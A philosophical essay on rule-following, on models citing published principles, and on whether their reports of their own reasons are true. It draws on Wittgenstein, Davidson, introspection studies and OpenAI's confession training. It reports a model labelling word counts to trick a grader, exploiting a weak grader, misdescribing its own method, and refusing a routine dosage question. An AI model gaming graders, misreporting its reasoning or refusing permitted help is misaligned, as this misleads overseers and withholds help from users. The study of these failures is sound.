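Malcolm has a better reply: a practice depends on background agreement, but people don't appeal to that agreement within the practice. Wittgenstein asks in *Zettel*, a collection of his remarks, whether human agreement decides what is red. He imagines asking a group of people which colour word occurs to each of them and going by the majority. We don't do that, and nobody taught us to. Malcolm adds the example of drivers at a busy London junction. If they didn't generally agree about which way a sign pointed, it would no longer work as a sign. But a driver who wants to know which way to turn looks at the sign instead of asking the other drivers.

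The same distinction helps with the cow. People who learn the word "horse" also learn what to do when they are unsure, such as going closer or fetching a lamp. The next morning, the 17,000 would take back what they had said and admit that they had been wrong, not claim that the animal had changed. So by their own practice, what they said in the dark was a mistake. Boghossian could rightly answer that this selects some of the community's responses over others. But the selection is part of the practice, because people teach it along with the word. The reply therefore explains how everyone can be wrong at once, but it gives up the claim that agreement alone makes an answer correct.

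Neither Malcolm nor Baker and Hacker fully explain a mistake that no possible check would reveal. Baker and Hacker would say the rule makes it a mistake, and Malcolm would ask how a rule could do that without people who apply it. The mistakes that matter for a model's published principles are mostly ordinary oversights.

### Citing a published principle

Some developers publish documents, sometimes called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. A model that cites such a document is not relying on a private standard, because anyone can read the text and judge whether the output fits it.

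An invented clause reads, "The assistant does not give personal medical advice." A user writes that she took two painkillers an hour ago and asks when she can take more. The packet, which she has thrown away, tells people to wait four hours. The model recognizes the brand but declines to answer, and says the clause required it to decline.

The user thinks the model is wrong, because repeating what is printed on a packet isn't advice. An outside auditor, who checks the model against the document, thinks it is right, because telling the user that she can take more in three hours would have meant applying the instructions to her own case, which makes the advice personal. The developer agrees with the user and says it wrote the clause to stop the model from diagnosing illnesses. All three agree about most other requests. For instance, they think the model may explain how painkillers work but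 may not tell someone what is causing her rash.

The developer, users and auditors all take part in the practice that gives the clause its meaning, but in different roles. "Medical" and "advice" are ordinary English words, and users and auditors know how to use them as well as the developer does. But only the developer can amend the clause, define its terms or publish examples, and train the model accordingly.

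A developer's power to change a rule doesn't guarantee that it applies the rule correctly every time. If the developer's verdict on each output settled whether the output conformed, nothing it approved could break the clause. The developer would then be in the diarist's position, even with the text published on its website. For the clause to be a standard, other people must be able to challenge the developer's verdicts, for example by citing the clause's wording, the developer's earlier decisions or the reasons it gave for them.

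Courts deal with similar disputes about legal texts. In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) cites the US Supreme Court's 1893 decision that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although biologists class them as fruit. Schlangen sees this as a choice between two norms, one that fits biology and one that fits how people use the word. Suppose an importer had declared his tomatoes as fruit a year before the decision. If ordinary usage already determined what "vegetable" meant in the tax law, his declaration was wrong when he made it. If the law left the question open until the court settled it, he had broken no rule.

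The outcome of the painkiller dispute likewise depends on why the three parties disagree. If another page of the document defines "advice" to include telling a user when to take a medicine, then the auditor is right, the refusal conformed all along, and the developer has misread its own document, even if everyone at the company read it the same way.

Perhaps nothing in the text, the published examples or the ordinary use of the words decides the case. If so, the model's statement that the clause *required* a refusal is too strong, though the clause may have *allowed* one. The developer could rule that refusals are required from then on, but that wouldn't show that the model's statement was true.

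If users, auditors and the developer disagreed about most requests even after discussion, the clause would be like the thousand-digit multiplications. A majority vote could produce a verdict on each request, but the verdict would come from the vote rather than from the clause, and nobody would learn anything about what the model had to do from its citing the clause.

### Whether models take part

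In these examples, the judges are people. Philosophers disagree about whether a model that cites a principle takes part in the practice or only produces text for others to judge.

Schlangen, writing when GPT-3 was a leading model, distinguished *norm conformance* from *norm participation*. A program that captions pictures conforms if its captions match the ones people gave. A person who says "there is a tiger" participates, because she also commits herself to there being a four-legged animal in front of her, and others can challenge her. A friend may point out that the animal has spots, so it is a leopard, or ask who says that people ought to use the word that way. Such exchanges are common. A study he cites found that speakers of several languages tried to clear up a problem of understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. He thought the language systems of the time could only conform.

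Chatbots now answer challenges and withdraw claims, so the argument can't rest on their inability to do so. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, grants that they do both but considers the results simulations of assertion. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means making a commitment that others can hold you to. Sambrotta thinks nobody makes such a commitment when a model produces a sentence. He doesn't think training with human feedback changes this, because adults who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas feedback to a model only adjusts its statistical patterns.

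In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that no improvement in models' abilities could settle whether they take part in the practice. Taking part means having a standing in which others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and withdraw one's entitlement to say it. Fenoglio thinks that in exchanges between people and language models, only the people have this standing, and that no behaviour could prove that a model had it. He applies this to Lindsey's experiments on introspection, which he takes to show causal connections between a model's states and its reports, not commitments. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems this standing.

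If Fenoglio is right, tests of participation that look only at a model's answers will be inconclusive. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) examined one answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments, then challenged the model with morally loaded words and an imagined finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. He concludes that models' explanations are tools in our practice of giving reasons and "not yet unambiguous participants in it". A single answer is weak evidence, and on Fenoglio's view even a clear withdrawal would not have shown that the model took part in the practice.

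Others find Brandom's philosophy more favourable to models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that it suits the design of language models because it explains meaning by how sentences follow from one another rather than by how words represent things. Sambrotta cites a 2026 article by Simonelli as an example of the proposal that something could grasp concepts without being conscious. These arguments could show that a model's sentences have meaning, or even that the model understands them, but someone who agrees with Fenoglio could accept both conclusions and still deny that the model has any standing.

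Sambrotta's claim that models respond only to statistical norms about which words go together is easier to challenge. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy". Developers first train models to predict the next token, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all they do. Llama's arithmetic with months is a good counterexample. The objection doesn't affect Sambrotta's point about commitments, because a network could do any kind of calculation without being answerable to anyone.

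Wittgenstein seems to have required less than Sambrotta does. In a passage that Malcolm quotes, one chimpanzee scratches a figure in the earth and another scratches a row of the same figures. Wittgenstein says this would not be giving a rule and following it, whatever went on in their minds. But if there were instruction, imitation, reward and punishment, and the trained chimpanzee then continued figures it had never seen, he would say that one wrote down rules and the other followed them. A model's training resembles the pupil's training in several ways. But Wittgenstein's chimpanzees also teach each other, so the example gives more support to the claim that a model can follow a rule than to the claim that it is a full member of the practice.

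Whether a model's report is true doesn't depend on how this argument is resolved. If the recorded voice in a lift announces the third floor when the lift is at the second, the announcement is wrong, even though the lift has made no commitment. The words have a public use, and passengers who rely on them will get out at the wrong floor. The dispute matters more for deciding who is responsible for the mistake. Schlangen argues that organizations must take responsibility for the apparent commitments of the systems they deploy, because the systems can't "suffer the consequences".

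Standing also can't explain why a model produced a particular output. Suppose two companies run identical copies of a model, and only one company belongs to a future institution that gives its copy the kind of standing Fenoglio describes. If both copies receive the same request and run the same computation, they refuse for the same reasons, so a guidance claim must be true of both or neither. But if "I followed the principle" means that the model was answerable to others for keeping to it, the statement could be true of one copy and false of the other.

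### One verdict, different reasons

Suppose two systems decline the painkiller question. The *advice system* declines because the user is asking what to do about her own health. The *phrase system* declines because her message contains the words "I took". Both cite the clause. Both also learned to explain refusals from the same examples, so when asked to justify themselves, they both reply that the answer depends on the user's circumstances. An auditor who thinks the refusal is correct will accept both explanations, and on Kripke's account is entitled to say that both systems applied the clause.

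Further questions might expose the phrase system, since it would decline to help someone who wrote "I took the train to Leeds" and would tell a user who wrote "My doctor gave me these" to double the dose. Millière and Buckner warn that models can succeed on tests for the wrong reasons, then fail when someone changes a trivial detail. But developers can correct the failures that auditors find, for instance by adding more phrases, until auditors find no others. Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that however reliable models become, we can't trust them to have settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. That may be too pessimistic, since researchers can also look inside the networks, but a record of approved answers doesn't show how a system reached them.

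Public practice determines which principle a published clause expresses and, in most cases, what that principle requires. The system's computation could not settle this. For example, a rival to the published clause might forbid personal medical advice except on 29 February. The two clauses agree on every other day, and a system might never have run on a 29 February. But nobody who teaches, cites or disputes the published clause uses it with that exception, so a system that gave personal medical advice on that date would break it. An identity claim requires a definite principle, which practice supplies, but it also requires the system to have applied that principle rather than the rival. The practice of the people around the system can't guarantee that.

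Auditors could make inspecting the network part of their practice. If they found that the phrase system responded to "I took", they would stop accepting its explanation but still accept its refusal. Their practice would also determine what they meant by "because of the clause", for example that a system must respond to what a request asks for and not just to its wording. But the phrase system would already have failed that condition before the inspection, so its explanation was false while the auditors still accepted it.

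## Giving a reason and describing a process

An auditor who inspects a network to find out why it refused a request treats the model's explanation, "I applied the clause", as a description of what happened inside the network. People rarely treat each other's explanations this way. When a friend says why she left a party early, she hasn't watched an event in her head, and nobody asks her for evidence of one. Wittgenstein thought philosophers were wrong to treat such remarks as reports of inner processes. If a model's statements about its rules are like the friend's remark, it may be a mistake to check them against the network's circuits.

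### Confessions, reasons and causes

In the second part of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that when someone confesses what he was thinking, the criteria for the truth of the confession "are not the criteria for a true description of a process". Suppose a woman admits after a meeting that she was thinking about her holiday. Her colleagues consider whether she is sincere, whether she understands her own words, and whether the confession fits the rest of what she says and does, not how accurately she observed her thoughts. For Wittgenstein, a true confession matters because of what others can conclude from it, and those conclusions don't depend on whether it correctly reports a process.

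Wittgenstein makes a related point about dreams. We don't normally ask whether a man who truthfully tells us his dream has misremembered it. Wittgenstein allows that people could introduce a new criterion for whether the account agreed with the dream, which would let them distinguish the account's truth from the speaker's truthfulness. Researchers who trace circuits have arguably introduced such a criterion for language models' reports about themselves.

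The Blue Book similarly distinguishes reasons from causes. A claim about what caused an action is a hypothesis, which gains support if actions of that kind regularly follow the same conditions. A person who gives her reason for acting isn't offering a hypothesis and doesn't need a series of observations. Wittgenstein adds that giving a reason can mean telling the way one actually went, or describing a way that leads to the same place in accordance with accepted rules. A chess player who moved her knight on a hunch may explain afterwards that the move protected her queen. If she is describing a way to reach the move, her explanation is good even if she never thought about the queen.

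### Davidson's reply

Donald Davidson answered this line of thought in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He agreed that a reason shows what made an action seem worth doing. But someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. Suppose a shop manager refuses a refund. He knows the policy forbids it, and he also dislikes the customer. Either would make sense of the refusal. If he says he refused because of the policy, he is claiming more than that the policy supports what he did. Davidson thought the best account of this "because" was causal. On this account, the manager acted for the reason he gave only if that reason caused him to refuse.

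The Blue Book seems to offer a reply, since the manager can give his reason at once, without studying his past refusals. Davidson pointed out that people also know some ordinary causes this way. Someone who sees a rock hit a window knows that the rock broke it, although she couldn't state an exact law about rocks and glass. Wittgenstein's contrast shows that the manager doesn't learn his reason by collecting evidence, but the reason could still be a cause.

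But a reason must do more than cause an action to be the reason someone acted. In a later example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and realizes he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His reason caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason.

Something similar could happen with a model. Suppose a developer adds a clause against personal medical advice to a model's instructions, and the model then refuses a question about painkillers. When the developer deletes the clause, the model answers. The clause evidently made a difference, but perhaps any instruction containing the word "medical" would have had the same effect, even "Answer all medical questions in full". The model would then be wrong to say that it had followed the clause, because a rule guides behavior only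 if it causes that behavior through what it requires.

Davidson's argument is compatible with giving a reason simply to justify an action. Someone who says "the policy forbids it" may only be defending the refusal. But "I applied the policy" is about what the speaker did, so it normally describes how the speaker reached the refusal.

### How well people know their reasons

If reasons are causes, people may be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that they often are. In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

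In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the memorized words raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

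Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with theories about what would plausibly cause it, even when their explanations are correct. Anthropic's researchers gave a similar account of Haiku, which learned to explain sums from what people write about them. But Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their subjects may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and may sometimes have been right that another factor mattered more. The studies didn't show that people could never report such processes accurately.

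Later research has weakened the broad conclusion. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. In three studies, their reports correlated on average at .80, .86 and .57 with the weights that best fitted their choices. Participants were more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accuracy, so they probably weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. They were less accurate about the method they had used to combine the attributes.

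These participants knew which nine attributes were relevant, whereas shoppers have little reason to suspect that the position of a pair of stockings affects their choice. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People can often tell how much weight they gave a consideration and still miss an influence they didn't think of as a consideration.

The other main support for the pessimistic view has been *choice blindness*. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other picture. They pointed out the swap only 13% of the time, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two computer versions of the experiment, with 64 people in all. Participants often noticed swaps without saying so, and their pupils widened when the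 wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported it. The samples were small, particularly once the researchers had divided the trials by what people reported, but failing to mention a swap is still poor evidence that someone missed it.

Researchers still disagree about how much of Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument holds. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of theories of consciousness, considers it established that people report plausible theories about what caused their behaviour, though it gives the effect a narrower scope than they did. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests the wrong thing, because the causes of a decision process are different from the process itself.

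The objection fits Davidson's account well. Suppose a shopper chose the right-hand pair because its knit seemed finer, and it seemed finer because of where it lay. "I chose it for the knit" would then be true, because that reason caused her choice, although she would be wrong to deny that position had mattered. If she only thought of the knit when the interviewer asked, the same statement would be false. The stocking study can't distinguish between these two cases.

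### Avowals as expressions

People can be wrong about their reasons and still have an authority about their own minds that others lack. Wright (2000) lists the marks of this authority in *Self-Knowledge*. If someone says she has a headache, it is out of place to ask how she can tell, and it would be odd for her to say she doesn't know whether she has one. If she is sincere and understands the words, her statement is true. Statements about beliefs, hopes and intentions have less authority, because people can deceive themselves about these, but others still accept such a statement unless rejecting it makes better sense of what the speaker does.

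Some statements about oneself have neither kind of authority. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma infers that she loves Mr Knightley from how upset she is to learn that her friend loves him. Her conclusion is based on evidence and could be wrong. But as Wright notes, even this inference has to start from something she knows without inferring it, such as that the news upset her.

One explanation of the authority, the *expressivist* view, is that avowals are no more statements than the cries they replace. On this view, an avowal can be sincere or insincere, but not true or false.

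Critics of expressivism object that "I am in pain" behaves like a statement, because it implies that someone is in pain and can follow "if". Wright thinks expressivists can answer this. "I promise to be on time" can also follow "if", but a person who says it is usually making a promise, not describing one. He rejects expressivism for other reasons. A secret agent under torture may show no sign of pain while his captors detect it with their instruments. If his authority came only from expressing pain, they would know about his pain better than he does, which is absurd. Someone can also think "my headache has gone" without expressing anything, and the thought has the same authority as the spoken words.

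The view is even harder to apply to "I applied principle P". People have no natural cry for having applied a principle, so the sentence has nothing to replace. A model's statement about pain doesn't replace a cry either, because the model learned the words from text. It is also unclear whether a model can be sincere or insincere. A person is insincere when she says one thing and believes another, so a model would need something like a belief that its words could fail to match. The circuit study found a mismatch between Haiku's words and its method of adding, but no sign that Haiku also represented the correct account and withheld it.

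### Judgements that help to fix the facts

Wright has explored a different explanation, on which sincere judgements partly determine the facts they are about. Roughly, if conditions are good,

S intends to do A if and only if S judges that she intends to do A.

Conditions are good if, for example, she is attentive, understands the words and isn't deceiving herself. The same formula could hold for judgements about whether a table is square, but there a good judge is right because of the table's shape. Wright proposes that the person's judgement is part of what makes it true that she has the intention.

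John McDowell objected that if someone intends, for example, to type a full stop, only typing a full stop will carry out the intention, whatever she later thinks. Wright agrees, but says this doesn't address his question, which is what makes it true that she had *that* intention. He thinks the answer can't be independent of everything she goes on to say and do.

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who is told to add 2 and writes 1004 after 1000. His teacher may say that she meant him to write 1002, although she probably never thought about 1000 when she gave the instruction. Wright thinks we should accept what she says unless another interpretation makes better sense of her. Her sincere answer helps to settle which rule she meant, although no earlier event in her mind had settled it.

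Wright himself worries that this may amount to treating as basic something philosophers have failed to explain. It also depends on a kind of trust that we can withhold from models. According to Wright, we can't suppose that a person is sincere and understands her words but is chronically unreliable about what she hopes, believes and intends, without ceasing to treat her as someone with a mind. But a user can doubt everything a model says about its intentions and still find it useful for checking grammar. Perhaps this will change if we can make little sense of models' conduct without trusting what they say about their aims.

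Even for people, the proposal doesn't cover how they carried out a calculation. A pupil may have authority about which sum she meant to do, but if she got 95 from memory, her sincere judgment that she carried the 1 doesn't make it true.

A person's report about her own view can change that view, even if the report misdescribes what she thought before. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes research in which experimenters secretly switched people's answers to a moral survey, and their attitudes then showed a lasting shift. Someone who reads a switched answer as her own may come to agree with it. Her statement "this is my view" may then be true from then on, but it was false of the view she held when she filled in the survey.

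### Stating a reason as a commitment

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), connects first-person authority with making up one's mind. A person who wonders whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky, not into herself. When she says "I believe it will rain", she commits herself to the claim that it will rain. Moran contrasts this with learning about one's own attitude as an observer would. A patient might accept her analyst's evidence that she resents her brother, yet find nothing to resent when she thinks about him. She can then report the resentment only on the basis of that evidence, not from her own judgment of her brother.

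On this account, someone who says "I refused because the clause forbids it" is partly endorsing the clause as a reason to refuse. Her statement is then open to criticism if the clause gives no such reason, or if she ignores the clause in similar cases without withdrawing what she said. Sambrotta, Fenoglio and their opponents dispute whether a model can make commitments at all. On Moran's account, a commitment must also show in later conduct.

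But honouring a commitment doesn't make an account of the past true. The manager who refused the refund out of dislike may tell everyone it was because of the policy, feel bound by his words and apply the policy fairly to every later customer. He has then kept the commitment he made, but his statement about why he refused the first customer is still false.

### Whether a model lasts long enough

Keeping a commitment also requires someone who persists over time, and introspection may too. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that introspection takes time and so requires a subject who persists throughout. She draws on Derek Parfit's view that a person persists through overlapping connections of memory, belief and desire with the right kind of cause. A chatbot has a record of the conversation, which it rereads at each step, and different data centres may handle different steps. She thinks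 such a record can't provide the right connections. On her view, a model that talks about its inner life is like a character in a novel whose diary can be full of introspection although nobody exists to introspect.

A model's internal activity, as well as the text, can connect its earlier and later steps. In Lindsey's "bread" experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 gave different accounts of the same text depending on its earlier internal activity. This is far less than the psychological connections Parfit describes, but it is a causal link between an earlier state and a later report about it.

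Zakharova acknowledges that some philosophers would say a subject could introspect even if it existed only for a moment. Others hold a "lightweight" view, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She replies that the lightweight view would count too many merely self-regulating systems as introspective.

Zakharova also has an objection that doesn't depend on persistence. In an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, a model estimated its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. It did so by examining text it had just written, and it could have done the same with another model's text. She concludes that it might correctly detect a high temperature but be wrong about whose it was. Genuine introspection is supposed to exclude this error, since a person who feels hungry can't wonder whether the hunger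 is someone else's.

These arguments concern whether a model's report is introspection, not whether it is true. Persistence matters more for commitments, where an institution may provide it. A bank can keep a promise after the clerk who made it has left, because it has records and staff whose job is to honour its promises. A developer could store a model's statements about its principles and hold the model to them in later conversations. But the commitment might then belong to the developer, as the clerk's promise belongs to the bank.

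### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make models report their own failures. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output after its answer, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions and aims the answer should have satisfied, whether it satisfied each one, and anything uncertain. A separate model grades the confession on its completeness, the accuracy of its analysis and how well it covers the uncertainties. This grade never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to a broken instruction doesn't lower that reward.

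In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model broke instructions in half the cases, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, and if it broke them in a tenth of cases, it failed to confess 44%. OpenAI says most of the missed confessions came from confusion, for instance about an ambiguous instruction, and describes the work as a proof of concept.

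The training needed no independent record of whether the model had complied. A critic inspired by Wittgenstein could therefore object that the confessions don't reveal what the model "really did". The grader compares one piece of text with others, and OpenAI doesn't describe it as examining the network, so the critic would say that agreement between two outputs shows only that training has made them agree.

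The criticism is too sweeping, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", then wrote in its confession that it had not kept to the counts. The first sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words as printed. The confession is about the letter, so the letter makes it true, and anyone can check it by counting the words. Comparing one output with another is therefore the right way to check a conformity claim.

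The criticism is stronger when a confession is about why the model did something. OpenAI says the model added the labels to trick the grader. The confession, as OpenAI paraphrases it, says only that the model tried to meet the counts and failed. Both descriptions fit the letter. Deciding between them requires evidence about what led the model to write the labels, which a grader who only checks the word counts doesn't have.

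OpenAI also ran an experiment in which a weak model graded both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to exploit the weak grader, so its answers scored higher even as they got worse according to a stronger evaluator. Its confessions nevertheless became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. This is good evidence that confessions don't necessarily follow whatever the grader rewards. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that will convince the grader.

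That explanation is plausible for word counts, but it may fail for hidden computations, where a familiar false story like Haiku's can be easier to produce and more convincing than the truth.

OpenAI says it grades confessions on honesty alone, yet the qualities it lists are completeness, accuracy and coverage. An honest person who miscounts gives an inaccurate confession, while a dishonest person may tell the truth because lying takes more effort. The training therefore rewards true reports directly, and honesty only when it produces them. The confessions also aren't commitments in Moran's sense. OpenAI deliberately kept their grades from affecting the answers, so a model that admits to miscounting has no added incentive to count properly next time. This makes the confessions more useful as reports, since a model that had to do better after every admission would have a reason to admit less.

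### Two answers to "how did you get 95?"

Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is a good justification of its answer. Every step is correct, anyone can check it, and together the steps prove the answer is 95. In the Blue Book's terms, the account describes a way that leads to the answer in accordance with accepted rules. The true history of how Haiku reached the answer would be a worse justification, because a reader who learned that one path put the sum near 92 and another made it end in 5 still wouldn't know why the estimate couldn't have been ten too low.

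Haiku's steps would have been the right reply to a pupil who asked how to get 95, but the user asked how Haiku had got it. Haiku answered that it had carried the 1. If the circuit account is right, that was false, even if a person might have said the same thing sincerely. Haiku could follow the method it cited by writing out the carry in every later sum, but the first 95 would still have come from the other two paths.
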